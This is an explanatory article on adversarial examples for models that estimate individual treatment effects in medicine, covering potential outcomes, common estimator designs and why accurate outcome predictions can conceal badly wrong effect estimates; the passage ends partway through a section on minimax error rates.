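# Adversarial examples for estimated individual treatment effects in medical models

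## Treatment effects and adversarial examples: the background

Some medical models help doctors decide whether to give a patient a drug by estimating how much that patient would benefit. They predict the patient's chance of recovery with the drug and without it, then take the difference. An adversarial example for such a model is a patient record with a small change chosen to make the estimated benefit as wrong as possible.

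In an invented example, the patient would recover with the drug but not without it. The model estimates the chance of recovery at 85% with the drug and 25% without, a gain of 60 percentage points. Anything above 50% counts as a prediction of recovery, so the model predicts both outcomes correctly. Changing the recorded blood pressure and weight by amounts no doctor would care about then moves the estimates to 55% and 45%. Both predictions are still correct, so an auditor who scored the model on its outcome predictions would find no mistake in either version of the record, but the estimated gain has dropped to 10 points. If the hospital gives the drug only to patients with an estimated gain of at least 20 points, this patient would miss out on a drug that would have worked.

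### Potential outcomes and treatment effects

Most medical prediction models do not estimate treatment effects. Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues (2024), in *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes*, contrast a risk score, which estimates how likely a patient is to develop diabetes, with a model that estimates how much an antidiabetic drug would change that risk. The risk score needs one prediction per patient, while estimating the drug's effect means comparing the patient's risk with and without the drug, and each patient will only ever be in one of those situations.

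The standard theory gives every patient two potential outcomes: y1, the outcome with treatment, and y0, the outcome without it. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, trace the idea to Jerzy Neyman's work on randomised experiments in 1923 and to Donald Rubin, who extended it in 1974 to data from ordinary practice. Before anyone decides on treatment, both outcomes are open. Afterwards one of them is the factual outcome, which the doctor can observe, and the other is the counterfactual outcome, which nobody will ever see. (Many papers call both of them "counterfactuals".)

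Hernán and Robins (2020), in their textbook *Causal Inference*, use two heart patients to show why individual treatment effects can't be observed. Five days after receiving transplants, Zeus is dead and Hera is alive. Suppose we somehow knew that both would have been alive without the operation. Scoring survival as 1 and death as 0, the effect y1 − y0 would be −1 for Zeus and 0 for Hera. But the hospital has only their outcomes with the transplant, so it can't calculate either effect.

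The average treatment effect (ATE), the mean of y1 − y0 over a population, is easier to estimate than an individual effect because a trial can compare a treated group with an untreated one. In the two large stroke trials that Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026) reanalysed in *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*, early aspirin reduced the number of patients left dead or dependent on others by about 13 per 1,000. That average could reflect a tiny benefit for everybody, or a large benefit for some patients and harm to others, so doctors would like more specific estimates.

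The more specific quantity is the individual treatment effect (ITE), and its name is misleading. Read literally, it should mean y1 − y0 for one person. *A Relative Error-Based Evaluation Framework of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators* (2025) defines it that way and then points out that nobody can recover it from data without strong assumptions. What models estimate in practice is the expected difference among patients who share the same features x:

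τ(x) = E[y1 − y0 | X = x]

Statisticians call this the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), and much of the machine-learning literature calls it the ITE. The van der Schaar Lab at Cambridge gives a typical question in *What is Individualised Treatment Effect Inference?*: how much would losing weight improve the survival of a 60-year-old with diabetes and heart disease? The lab's algorithms estimate the CATE, so the answer is an average over 60-year-olds with both conditions. Recording more features narrows the group, but, as *Statistical Learning for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025) notes, the result is still an average.

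A person's treatment effect can differ greatly from that average. Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE) and "Individual Treatment Effects" (ITE)*, simulates people who each have a recorded feature x and an unrecorded feature z. Treatment changes a person's outcome by 1 + x + z. When z has three times the spread of x and the correlation between them is −1/3, the CATE is exactly 1 at every value of x. A model that estimated the CATE perfectly would therefore predict the same modest benefit for everyone. But the individual effects have a standard deviation of about 2.8, so the treatment harms roughly 36% of these people.

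Randomising the treatment does not remove this gap. In another of Vegetabile's examples, the effect on a person is x1² − x2² + z² + 1, where the three features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. A model that uses only x1 should estimate x1² + 1, and a model that uses only x2 should estimate 3 − x2². For someone with x1 = 2 and x2 = 2, the correct estimate is +5 for the first model, −1 for the second, and +2 for a model that uses both features. All three are correct because an estimated effect can only be right or wrong relative to a particular list of recorded features. This matters when someone calls an altered estimate "wrong".

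### When data can reveal the effect

If certain conditions hold, the average over similar patients is something that data can supply. Write Y for the observed outcome and T for the treatment received (1 or 0). Then

τ(x) = E[Y | X = x, T = 1] − E[Y | X = x, T = 0]

The treatment effect for patients with features x is calculated as the mean outcome of the treated minus the mean outcome of the untreated. A model, whatever its internal design, replaces these two means with predictions, so its estimated effect is τ̂(x) = f̂(x,1) − f̂(x,0).

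One condition is consistency, which means that a treated patient's observed outcome equals that patient's y1 and an untreated patient's equals y0. This condition can fail when the treatment is vague. In an example from Hernán and Robins, Zeus dies of a heart attack at 49 if he gains 20 kg by exercising less, but not if he gains it by eating more. "Gaining 20 kg" therefore has no single outcome for him, so its effect has no definite value. Researchers usually also assume that one patient's treatment does not affect other patients' outcomes, which is not true of vaccines.

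Another condition is no unmeasured confounding. Among patients with the same recorded features, whether someone got the treatment must be unrelated to their potential outcomes. If surgeons prefer to transplant hearts into nonsmokers and nobody records who smokes, transplant patients will do better partly because they do not smoke, and the model will overestimate the benefit of the operation. Feuerriegel and colleagues warn that such an error can reverse the sign of the estimated effect. When Vegetabile let an unrecorded feature influence who got treated, the mean squared error of the estimated effects rose from about 0.02 or less to 5.7. No amount of data can test this condition, because the test would need the outcomes that treated patients would have had without treatment.

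The remaining condition is overlap, also called positivity, which requires every kind of patient to have some chance of being treated and some chance of going untreated. If surgeons transplant every patient in critical condition, the data contain no untreated critical patients, so the model extrapolates f̂(x,0) for them from patients who were less ill. Researchers can at least look for this problem by checking which kinds of patients are in the treated and untreated groups.

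A randomised trial secures overlap and the absence of unmeasured confounding because chance decides who gets the treatment, though overlap is guaranteed only for the kinds of patient the trial admits. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) states that randomisation does not guarantee consistency, whereas Hernán and Robins write that all the conditions hold by design in an ideal randomised experiment. The two sources differ mostly because Hernán and Robins's ideal trial also has a protocol that specifies the treatment, patients who all follow it, and no loss to follow-up, which randomisation alone does not provide.

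These conditions determine whether treatment effects can be identified from the data, but they do not protect a model against small changes in a patient's record. Even a model fitted to data from a flawless trial can give very different estimates for two nearly identical patients.

### Adversarial examples and poisoned data

For an ordinary classifier the definition is short. The classifier takes an input x and returns a label h(x). If the true label is y and the classifier has it right, an adversarial example is the nearest input that it gets wrong:

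minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to h(x′) ≠ y

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy and colleagues, who studied image classifiers. Researchers often set a perturbation limit θ, the largest change they will allow, and search within it for the input that maximizes the model's error, rather than searching for the smallest change that alters a classification. Setting a limit suits treatment effects better because an estimated effect is a number and can be badly wrong without crossing a decision threshold.

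Adversarial examples also affect medical classifiers. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a neural network that chose among three diagnoses and was right on 89.3% of 150 original images. Accuracy fell to 62.0% when each pixel's intensity could change by at most 2.1%, and to 34.7%, about the level of guessing, when the limit was 30%. Unlike these errors, the damage to the patient in the opening example would not show up in an accuracy score.

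A small change is also easy to define for images, because a person can look and see no difference. Changing every pixel of a chest X-ray by 2% leaves it looking the same. A patient record is a row in a table, and switching "diabetic" from no to yes makes it describe a different patient. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) argues more generally that the similarity measures used for images do not transfer to tables, and that methods built for images ignore the structure of tabular data.

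In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) separates evasion, in which someone alters the input to a finished model, from poisoning, in which someone tampers with training. Adversarial examples are a form of evasion, such as editing one patient's blood pressure before the model reads it, and they leave the model itself unchanged. Adding false patients to the trial data is data poisoning, and it can distort the estimates for people whose own records are accurate.

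NIST covers deliberate attacks and leaves ordinary inaccuracy out of scope. This distinction fits treatment-effect models poorly. A rounded lab value, or a real patient with an unusual combination of features, can also fall where a small change in the input causes a large change in the estimate. The model returns the same estimate for the same record, whether or not someone tampered with it.

### Two confusions of vocabulary

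In research on explaining algorithms, "counterfactual" has a separate meaning: a counterfactual explanation is a changed input that would have led to a different decision. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, imagines a woman whose bank's software has refused her a loan. The explanation might be that she would have been approved with €5,000 more in yearly salary and one fewer outstanding loan. An adversarial example might be an application that the software approves because she claims two more pets than she has.

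People confuse adversarial examples with counterfactual explanations because the same formula can find both. Freiesleben distinguishes them mainly by whether the model has to be wrong about the input, which is required for an adversarial example but not for an explanation. A counterfactual outcome is different from both. It is what would have happened to the same patient, with the same features, under a different treatment, whereas a counterfactual explanation describes the model.

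The word "adversarial" is misleading in a similar way. In hospital data, treated and untreated patients differ because doctors choose whom to treat. *Adversarially Balanced Representation for Continuous Treatment Effect Estimation* (Kazemi and Ester, 2024) reduces this difference by training two networks against each other. An encoder turns each patient's features into a new set of numbers, and a treatment predictor uses those numbers to predict which dose the patient received. Training makes the predictor more accurate while adjusting the encoder to make it less accurate, until the numbers contain little information about the dose. A third network then predicts outcomes from these numbers.

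The adversarial contest takes place only during training and does not involve searching for a harmful change to a patient's record. Kazemi and Ester tested how robust the estimates are when treatment choices skew the data to different degrees. Their result does not show whether the estimates would hold up after a small change to one patient's features.

### An answer nobody can fully check

Papangelou and colleagues (2018) first posed the problem of adversarial examples for treatment-effect models, and called the altered inputs adversarial patients. Their problem differs from the usual one in its definition, because the usual condition, h(x′) ≠ y, requires someone to know y. A person can label a photograph by looking at it, but a treatment effect depends on both y1 and y0, and the hospital observes only one of them for each patient.

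If the doctor in the opening example gives the drug and the patient recovers, the patient's file records the outcome with the drug but not the outcome without it. If an edit made the model predict no recovery with the drug, the file would show that the prediction was wrong. But if an edit raises the predicted chance of recovery without the drug from 25% to 45%, nothing in the file can show which figure is closer to the truth. The usual measure of error for these models, PEHE, compares estimated effects with true ones, so it requires both outcomes. Researchers have to simulate patients whose two outcomes they know, or fill in the missing outcome with that of a similar patient who had the other treatment.

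The estimate from the unaltered record cannot be assumed correct either. Chen and colleagues tested 17 methods on unaltered records from the two aspirin trials, which enrolled 19,435 and 21,106 patients. They could not check individual effects, so they grouped patients with similar estimates and compared each group's estimated effect with the observed difference between its treated and untreated members. None of the methods was consistently reliable, and effects learned from one part of a trial did not generalize to patients held out from the same trial. So when an edit too small to change the true effect much moves an estimated gain from 60 points to 10, at least one of the two estimates must be badly wrong, but a doctor cannot tell which from the edit alone.

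## How treatment-effect models are built

The edit in the opening example shrank the estimated gain by moving the two predictions in opposite directions. If both had fallen by 20 points, the estimated gain would still be 60. The model's design partly determines how easily an edit can change the difference between the two predictions.

### What subtraction does to a small change

Most designs predict both outcomes and subtract. The gradient ∇f̂(x,1) lists how fast the prediction with treatment changes as each feature in x changes, and ∇f̂(x,0) does the same for the prediction without treatment. The gradient of the estimated effect is the difference between them:

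∇τ̂(x) = ∇f̂(x,1) − ∇f̂(x,0)

If a slightly higher blood pressure raises both outcome predictions by 0.10, the estimated effect stays the same, but if it raises one and lowers the other by 0.10, the estimated effect changes by 0.20. So a model can have fairly stable outcome predictions and an unstable estimated effect, or unstable predictions and a fairly stable effect.

Medical statisticians call a feature prognostic if it affects the outcome whether or not the patient gets the treatment, and predictive if it changes how much the treatment helps. *Assessing Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (Papangelou, 2021) gives the example of a cancer-style trial in which age affects survival under either treatment, but a gene mutation affects the survival of patients on the new drug. Some features are both prognostic and predictive. In a perfect model, a purely prognostic feature would change both predictions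 equally and cancel out when one is subtracted from the other.

Whether a feature is purely prognostic depends on the scale used to measure the treatment effect. Suppose a drug multiplies everyone's odds of recovery by nine. A patient with a 25% chance of recovering untreated rises to 75%, a gain of 50 points, while a patient with a 75% chance rises to about 96%, a gain of 21. A feature that distinguishes these two patients doesn't affect the odds ratio, but it does affect the gain in probability, so the estimated gain should change with it.

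Fitting errors can make the estimated benefit of a treatment vary with a patient's features when the true benefit does not. Suppose each extra decade of age lowers the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points, with or without the drug. A model fitted to a limited number of patients might put the drop at 13 points for treated patients and 6 for untreated ones. The two slopes are wrong by only 3 and 4 points, but the estimated benefit now falls by 7 points per decade when it should stay flat. Curth and van der Schaar (2021), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, bound this error using the fact that the squared error of the difference is at most twice the sum of the two squared errors. Here the squared error is 49, just under the limit of 50, because the two slopes are wrong in opposite directions. If both slopes had been too steep by the same amount, the errors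 would have cancelled.

### One model or two

The simplest design is the S-learner (S for "single"), described by Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017) in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*. The analyst adds the treatment to the table as a column coded 1 or 0 and fits one model to all patients' observed outcomes. To estimate the effect for one patient, the analyst runs that patient's record through the model with the treatment column set to 1 and then to 0, and subtracts the second prediction from the first. Epidemiologists call this method g-computation, according to *Meta-Learners for Estimation of Causal Effects* (2022).

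If the single model is a plain linear regression, the estimated effect is the coefficient on the treatment column, which is the same for every patient. Editing a patient's record therefore cannot change the estimate, but the estimate is also useless for deciding whom to treat. Shalit, Johansson and Sontag (2016), in *Estimating individual treatment effect*, tested such a regression on the IHDP benchmark, which combines real features of 747 infants and their mothers with simulated outcomes. Its error (the square root of PEHE) was 5.8, compared with 2.5 for separate regressions on the treated and untreated groups.

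A more flexible S-learner can give different patients different effects. A small change to a patient's features then alters the estimated effect through the interactions the model has learned between the treatment column and the other features, which may be very few. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) points out that the model can overlook the treatment because it is only one column among many. In a simulation by Künzel and colleagues, by contrast, 97.5% of the trees in a random forest split on treatment first, and after that split the single model behaved like two separate ones.

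The T-learner (T for "two") fits one model to treated patients and another to untreated patients, then estimates a new patient's treatment effect by subtracting the untreated model's prediction from the treated model's. Künzel and colleagues show how this can go wrong with an example in which the treatment adds exactly 1 to everyone's outcome. There are only ten treated patients, so the analyst fits them with a straight line. There are many untreated patients, and those with x between 0 and 0.5 look different from the rest, so the analyst fits a more complicated function with jumps at 0 and 0.5. Each model is a reasonable choice for its own data, but their difference also jumps at 0 and 0.5. As a result, patients at x = 0.49 and x = 0.51 get clearly different estimates, even though the treatment effect is the same for both.

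That example contains everything required for an adversarial example, although nobody tampered with a record. It illustrates how T-learners can behave but doesn't measure how often they behave this way on medical data.

### Networks with shared layers

TARNet, which Shalit and colleagues introduced, is a compromise between one model and two. A patient's features first pass through several shared layers, which turn them into a new set of numbers, Φ(x). These numbers then go into two branches, one predicting the outcome with treatment and the other the outcome without it:

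τ̂(x) = h₁(Φ(x)) − h₀(Φ(x))

During training, each patient's observed outcome adjusts only the shared layers and the branch for the treatment that patient received. Shalit and colleagues also weight the patients so that the treated and untreated groups count equally, regardless of size. They gave each treatment its own branch because a single treatment column can lose its influence among many learned features.

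Papangelou and colleagues used a network of this kind in their work on adversarial patients, and trained it on alternating batches of treated and untreated patients. Each batch updated the shared layers and the branch for that group.

A small change to a record passes through the shared layers before reaching both branches, and the estimated effect shifts to the extent that the branches respond differently. Sharing layers can help the branches respond alike, but those layers can also turn a small change into a large one before it reaches either branch. Papangelou and colleagues searched for and found small changes that distort the effects estimated by such networks.

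Part of the problem is how people train these networks. In *On Inductive Biases for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation*, Curth and van der Schaar (2021) observe that the usual penalty on complexity applies to each branch separately, so nothing encourages the difference between the branches to be simple. They call the resulting estimates highly unstable. One of their remedies penalises the difference between the branches' weights, and another predicts the treated outcome as the untreated outcome plus a separately penalised effect. In their simulations, both often made the estimated effects more accurate. These remedies would probably also make the estimates harder to manipulate, but the experiments measured accuracy on unaltered records.

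CFR (counterfactual regression) is TARNet with an extra term in the quantity that training minimises:

weighted prediction error + λ × complexity + α × distance between Φ(treated) and Φ(untreated)

The distance term trains the shared layers to make the treated and untreated groups look alike, which is also the aim of Kazemi and Ester's adversarial training. Shalit and colleagues justify the term with a bound on the error of the estimated effect. On new IHDP patients, the error fell from 0.95 for TARNet to 0.76 for CFR. In a randomised trial the groups already look alike, so the term has little effect.

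This term does not limit how much the model responds to a small change in its input, because it compares the two groups only as wholes. The groups can match perfectly even if two nearly identical patients end up far apart in Φ. This follows from the formula, and the IHDP results neither support nor contradict it.

DragonNet, a 2019 design by Shi and colleagues, adds a third branch that predicts the patient's propensity score, the probability of receiving the treatment. The shared layers therefore have to keep the information that explains who got treated, which is roughly the opposite of what CFR pushes them to do. Shi and colleagues wanted a better estimate of the average effect, but Curth and van der Schaar later used the same architecture for individual effects. On an adapted version of IHDP, its error was 0.687, compared with 0.689 for TARNet and 0.770 for two separate networks. The propensity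 branch isn't used in the subtraction, so it can affect sensitivity only by changing what the shared layers learn. The architecture alone doesn't determine whether that change makes the estimate easier or harder to move.

### Causal forests

A decision tree sorts patients with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether systolic blood pressure is above 140. In a causal tree, the questions are chosen to separate patients by how much they gain from the treatment, rather than by how good their outcomes are, as in an ordinary tree. The estimated effect for each final group, or "leaf", is the mean outcome of its treated patients minus that of its untreated patients. A causal forest combines many such trees, each grown on a different sample of the data. *Optimal Nonparametric Inference with Two-Scale Distributional Nearest Neighbors* (2018) credits the approach to Wager and Athey, who built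 on earlier work by Athey and Imbens.

Many forests also use "honest" splitting, which uses one part of the sample to choose the questions and a different part to estimate the effect in each leaf, so that the same fluke in the data can't both create a leaf and exaggerate the effect inside it. *A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Meta-Learners and Causal Forests* (2026), a study of marketing data, uses a forest of this kind.

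The output of a forest is a step function, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the steps. A gradient-based search therefore has no direction to follow. The same is true of S- and T-learners built from trees, which are common in medicine. For example, *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (2025) applied T-learners based on random forests and on XGBoost, a popular tree method, to data from two large trials.

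A forest's estimate can be unstable even where its gradient is zero. Suppose that 300 of its 1,000 trees split on a blood pressure between 139 and 141, and that the leaves on either side differ by 40 points. Changing the reading from 139 to 141 then moves the forest's estimate by 12 points. Anyone can find this jump by trying both values, and an ordinary measurement error could cause it. Averaging over trees softens the jumps when the trees split in different places, but trees grown on overlapping samples often split in similar places. Such jumps follow from how trees work, but measuring their size in a real medical forest would require an experiment.

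### Fitting the effect directly

Direct methods train a model to predict the treatment effect, y1 − y0. Because this difference is not observed for any patient, they train on a substitute that has the same average.

The transformed outcome is the easiest substitute to follow. In a trial that treats half its patients at random, each treated patient who recovers scores +2, each untreated patient who recovers scores −2, and everyone else scores 0. For patients like the one in the opening example, the average score is ½ × 0.85 × 2 − ½ × 0.25 × 2 = 0.60, which is the correct gain. A model that predicts the score from x therefore estimates the effect. When the chance of treatment varies between patients, the scores for those who recover become 1/π(x) and −1/(1 − π(x)), where π(x) is the propensity score. Individual scores are extremely noisy. Curth and van der Schaar measured an error of 2.285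 for this method on their version of IHDP, about three times that of two separate networks.

The DR-learner ("doubly robust") reduces the noise by starting from ordinary outcome predictions and correcting them with the observed outcome:

ỹ = f̂(x,1) − f̂(x,0) + T(Y − f̂(x,1))/π̂(x) − (1 − T)(Y − f̂(x,0))/(1 − π̂(x))

Suppose a treated patient in the same trial has a predicted chance of recovery of 0.85 with treatment and 0.25 without it. If the patient recovers, ỹ is 0.60 + 0.15/0.5 = 0.90, and if not, it is 0.60 − 0.85/0.5 = −1.10. With an 85% chance of recovery, these average to 0.60. A final model then learns to predict ỹ from x. The method is called "doubly robust" because ỹ has the right average if either the outcome predictions or the propensity scores are correct. This does not guarantee that the estimate is stable under small changes to a patient's record.

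Künzel and colleagues' X-learner fills in the missing outcome instead. For a treated patient, it takes the observed outcome minus the predicted untreated outcome, and for an untreated patient, the predicted treated outcome minus the observed one. It fits one effect model to each group's differences and takes a weighted average of the two models' estimates. In the ten-patient example, this mostly removes the false jumps because the effect model for the treated group is a straight line. Nie and Wager's R-learner subtracts predictions based on the features alone from both the outcome and the treatment, then fits the effect to what remains.

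Once a DR-learner is in use, a changed patient record enters only the final model. If that model is linear, a small change to the record cannot make the estimate jump, but there is no such assurance with a large network. The X-learner averages two effect models, and Künzel and colleagues suggest using the propensity score as the weight. A change that makes the patient look more likely to receive treatment can therefore also alter the estimate by shifting weight from one model to the other, even if neither model's own estimate changes. These are deductions from the formulas. Direct methods also have a drawback for auditors, because the final model does not predict how the patient would do untreated.

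### Prognostic features mistaken for predictive ones

In *Benchmarking Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Models through the Lens of Interpretability*, Crabbé, Curth and colleagues (2022) tested whether direct methods ignore prognostic features better than methods that subtract one predicted outcome from the other. They compared neural-network versions of the S-, T-, X- and DR-learners and TARNet, using real features from four datasets and simulated outcomes. A fifth of the features were prognostic, a fifth affected only the treated outcome and a fifth affected only the untreated outcome. They then measured each feature's contribution to the estimated effect by adding up the gradient along a path from a baseline record to the patient's own.

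When the predictive features had only weak effects, every model attributed much of the treatment effect to prognostic features. This error shrank as the predictive effects grew stronger and grew when the outcomes depended on the features in more complicated ways. The S-learner was the worst at identifying predictive features. The others performed about equally well, so fitting the effect directly had no clear advantage over subtraction.

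The S-learner also had the lowest PEHE when predictive effects were weak. Crabbé and colleagues attribute this to PEHE favoring any method whose estimates are close to zero, so a model that relies on the wrong features can still score well. They also found that CFR's balancing could backfire when doctors had mostly treated the patients who stood to gain most, because making the treated and untreated groups look alike removed the information that predicted the gain.

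These experiments show that prognostic features affect the treatment effects that fitted models estimate. They don't show how much a small change to a particular patient's record would change the estimate, because the path from the baseline record to the patient's can be long. Papangelou's thesis reports a similar confusion in Virtual Twins, a method that predicts each patient's outcomes with and without treatment and looks for features that explain the difference. In simulated trials where the treatment had no effect, Virtual Twins tended to rank prognostic features highest.

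### Pretrained models

The older designs are still in regular use. *SurvHTE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for outcomes such as survival time, includes causal forests and S- and T-learners. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* uses X- and R-learners for comparison because they had done well in earlier simulations. The main new design in 2025 and 2026 is the causal foundation model, which does not have to be fitted to the trial being analyzed.

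*Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) describes models built by training a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on a huge number of artificial datasets. A program generates each dataset, so the developers know every patient's outcome under both treatments and can train the network to recover the effect from one observed outcome per patient. A hospital then supplies its whole table of past patients along with the new patient's record, and the network returns an estimate without further training. Two of these models, Do-PFN and CausalPFN, predict the outcome under each treatment and subtract one from the other. CausalFM, from *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), directly outputs a distribution for the difference.

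Stith and colleagues compared CausalPFN, Do-PFN and CausalFM with carefully tuned older methods on job-training data with simulated outcomes. A T-learner had the best average rank for individual effects, 1.40, with CausalPFN close behind at 1.75. CausalPFN took 18 seconds and the T-learner half an hour, most of it spent on tuning. The X-learner ranked well below both, though it has done well elsewhere, so the best method still depends on the data. Do-PFN and CausalFM shrank their estimates of the average effect most of the way to zero. Such a model's estimates may barely change when a record is edited, simply because it predicts a small effect for everyone, so low sensitivity is of little value unless the model is also accurate.

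Results on medical data are less encouraging. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (Mourao, Hajage and colleagues, 2026) simulated patients from two clinical datasets and estimated only average effects. In samples of 200 from the first dataset, where the true effect was −0.062, the general-purpose pretrained model TabPFN was off by an average of 0.043 as an S-learner and 0.032 as a T-learner. CausalPFN's 95% intervals contained the true effect only 76% of the time.

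Neither team altered patient records, so we can only infer the effects of small changes from the architecture. A transformer has a usable gradient, unlike a forest. Its estimate for one new patient does not depend on the other new patients in the batch, so editing a new patient's record can change only that patient's estimate. But the model also takes the table of past patients as input each time it runs, so changing a row in that table can change a new patient's estimate without retraining.

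## How correct outcome predictions can hide a wrong effect

A model can predict both outcomes correctly and still misjudge how much the treatment helps. Papangelou and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary patient who would have a good outcome with treatment (y1 = 1) and a bad one without it (y0 = 0). The model predicts a 0.9 chance of a good outcome with treatment and 0.2 without, an estimated effect of 0.7. A search for the largest error among nearby records finds a second patient with nearly the same features and the same two potential outcomes. For this patient, the model predicts 0.6 and 0.4, an estimated effect of only 0.2.

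With a cut-off of 0.5, the model classifies all four outcomes correctly, but its estimate of the treatment's benefit drops by 0.5 between the two patients. Papangelou and colleagues count the second patient as adversarial for tasks such as identifying the subgroup that benefits, where the estimated effect should change smoothly from one patient to the next.

### What correct classification leaves open

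A prediction is classified correctly if it is on the right side of 0.5, however far from 0.5 it is. If y1 = 1 and y0 = 0, the prediction with treatment must be above 0.5 and the prediction without it must be 0.5 or lower. The difference must then be positive, but it could be 0.51 − 0.50 = 0.01 or 1 − 0 = 1. If both outcomes are good (y1 = y0 = 1), both predictions are between 0.5 and 1, so they can differ by almost 0.5 in either direction even though the treatment has no effect.

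| Outcome with treatment (y1) | Outcome without (y0) | y1 − y0 | Possible estimated effect | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | above 0, up to 1 | almost 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 to just below 0 | almost 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | between −0.5 and 0.5 | almost 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 |

So correct classification determines the sign of the estimated effect only when the treatment changes the outcome, and it never determines the effect's size.

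The model can also rank patients in the wrong order by treatment effect, even when it classifies all their outcomes correctly. For a patient who would recover either way, it might predict 0.96 with treatment and 0.51 without. The estimated effect is then 0.45, more than twice the 0.2 for the second patient above, who needs the treatment to recover.

Moving the cut-off doesn't solve the problem. With a cut-off of c, the estimated effect can be off by up to c when both outcomes are bad and by almost 1 − c when both are good. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 limits the first error to 0.1 but lets the second reach nearly 0.9.

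### Four ways to measure the error

The misclassification rate is the share of patients whose observed outcome the model puts on the wrong side of the cut-off. It does not measure how far each prediction is from the cut-off, so it does not reveal the wrong effect here.

The average factual loss is more sensitive because it uses the predicted probabilities themselves. With log-loss, a common version, the loss is −ln(0.9) = 0.11 for the first patient if she gets the treatment and does well, and −ln(0.6) = 0.51 for the second. But the loss is also 0.51 whenever the model correctly gives someone a 60% chance of doing well and that person does well, so a loss of that size doesn't prove the model made a mistake.

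Factual loss can fall while the estimated effect becomes less accurate. Suppose a treated patient would do well either way, and a small change to her record raises her predicted probability of doing well with treatment from 0.7 to 0.95 and lowers the one without treatment from 0.6 to 0.52. Her factual loss falls from 0.36 to 0.05, but her estimated effect rises from 0.1 to 0.43, although the true effect is zero. Papangelou and colleagues note that changes chosen to distort the effect can make a model more confident in a correct factual prediction.

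PEHE measures error in the estimated effect directly. It averages the squared difference between the estimated and true effects over all patients, so a small group with large errors barely affects it. If a model is exactly right for 99% of patients and off by 0.5 for the other 1%, its PEHE is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, and the square root, which papers usually report, is 0.05. A model that is off by 0.05 for every patient has the same score, though its errors would rarely matter.

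A low PEHE limits how many patients can have bad estimates, but it doesn't show which patients they are. The share with an error of at least e can't exceed PEHE/e², so a PEHE of 0.0025 means that at most 1% are off by 0.5 or more, and at most 0.25% are off by 1 or more.

The worst-case error near one patient is the largest error in the estimated effect over all records within θ of that patient's record. It can be 0.5 even for a patient whose own estimate is perfect, if one of the bad 1% is within θ.

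Even when a classifier is rarely wrong, a large share of inputs can be close to an error. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) studies inputs made of n yes-or-no features, with every combination equally likely. If a classifier is wrong about 1% of these inputs, then for large n an adversary can reach an error from half of all inputs by changing about 1.17√n features, or 37 out of 1,000. The proof depends on the size of the region where the classifier is wrong, so the same reasoning should apply to a region where an estimated effect is off by 0.5. The result is less worrying for a typical medical table. With 25 features, the paper's bound that holds for every n allows up to seven changes, enough to describe a different patient, and in real medical data some combinations of features are more likely than others.

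### A bound on the average error

PEHE depends on outcomes that nobody observes, so Shalit and colleagues proved an upper bound on it:

PEHE ≤ 2(ε_CF + ε_F − 2σ_Y²) ≤ 2(ε_F(t=0) + ε_F(t=1) + B_Φ · IPM − 2σ_Y²)

The factual loss ε_F is the expected squared error in predicting outcomes under the treatments that patients actually received. The counterfactual loss ε_CF is what that error would be if doctors tended to make the opposite choice for each kind of patient. The leading factor of 2 comes from the inequality used earlier to limit the error in the two age slopes.

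The second step replaces ε_CF because it can't be measured. The terms ε_F(t=0) and ε_F(t=1) are the factual losses in the untreated and treated groups. IPM (integral probability metric) is the distance CFR penalises between those groups, and the constant B_Φ scales it. The last term, σ_Y², accounts for variation in outcomes among patients with the same features. It is the smallest of four such variances, one for each of the two potential outcomes under the actual treatment choices and under the reversed ones.

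In a randomised trial the IPM term is zero. Suppose the features fully determine the outcomes, so σ_Y² is also zero, and the squared error is 0.04 in each group. The bound is then 2 × (0.04 + 0.04) = 0.16. A model could reach this bound if its effect estimates were off by 0.4 for every patient, or off by 1 for 16% of patients and right for the rest.

The bound gives no guarantee for an individual patient because every error in it is an average over the population. If one patient in 10,000 is of a certain kind, an error of 1 for that kind adds only 0.0001 to PEHE. An altered record may describe a kind of patient who almost never occurs, and then the model's error on that record barely affects the average.

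The theorem is also hard to apply outside trials. For most choices of distance, Shalit and colleagues can't compute B_Φ, so they treat it as part of α, the weight CFR places on balancing the groups. Their proof covers squared error, and they note that it doesn't immediately apply to the log-loss they use for yes-or-no outcomes, which Papangelou and colleagues also use.

In *Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026) replace the distance between groups with the mutual information between treatment and the transformed features, which measures how much information those features contain about who got treated. Lower mutual information gives a smaller upper bound on the gap between counterfactual and factual loss, but both losses are still population averages.

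### From average error to worst-case error

It would be useful to know how much harder it is to estimate the effect well for every patient than to estimate it well on average. Liu and Neykov (2026), in *Global minimax rates for heterogeneous treatment effect estimation*, answer this for the best possible method. They derive minimax rates, which describe how fast the error can shrink as the number of patients n grows, in the hardest problem of a given type. If the propensity score and the untreated outcome vary smoothly enough with the features, the rates are:

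average squared error: n^(−2/(2 + d/γ))

largest squared error for any patient: (log n / n)^(2/(2 + d/γ))

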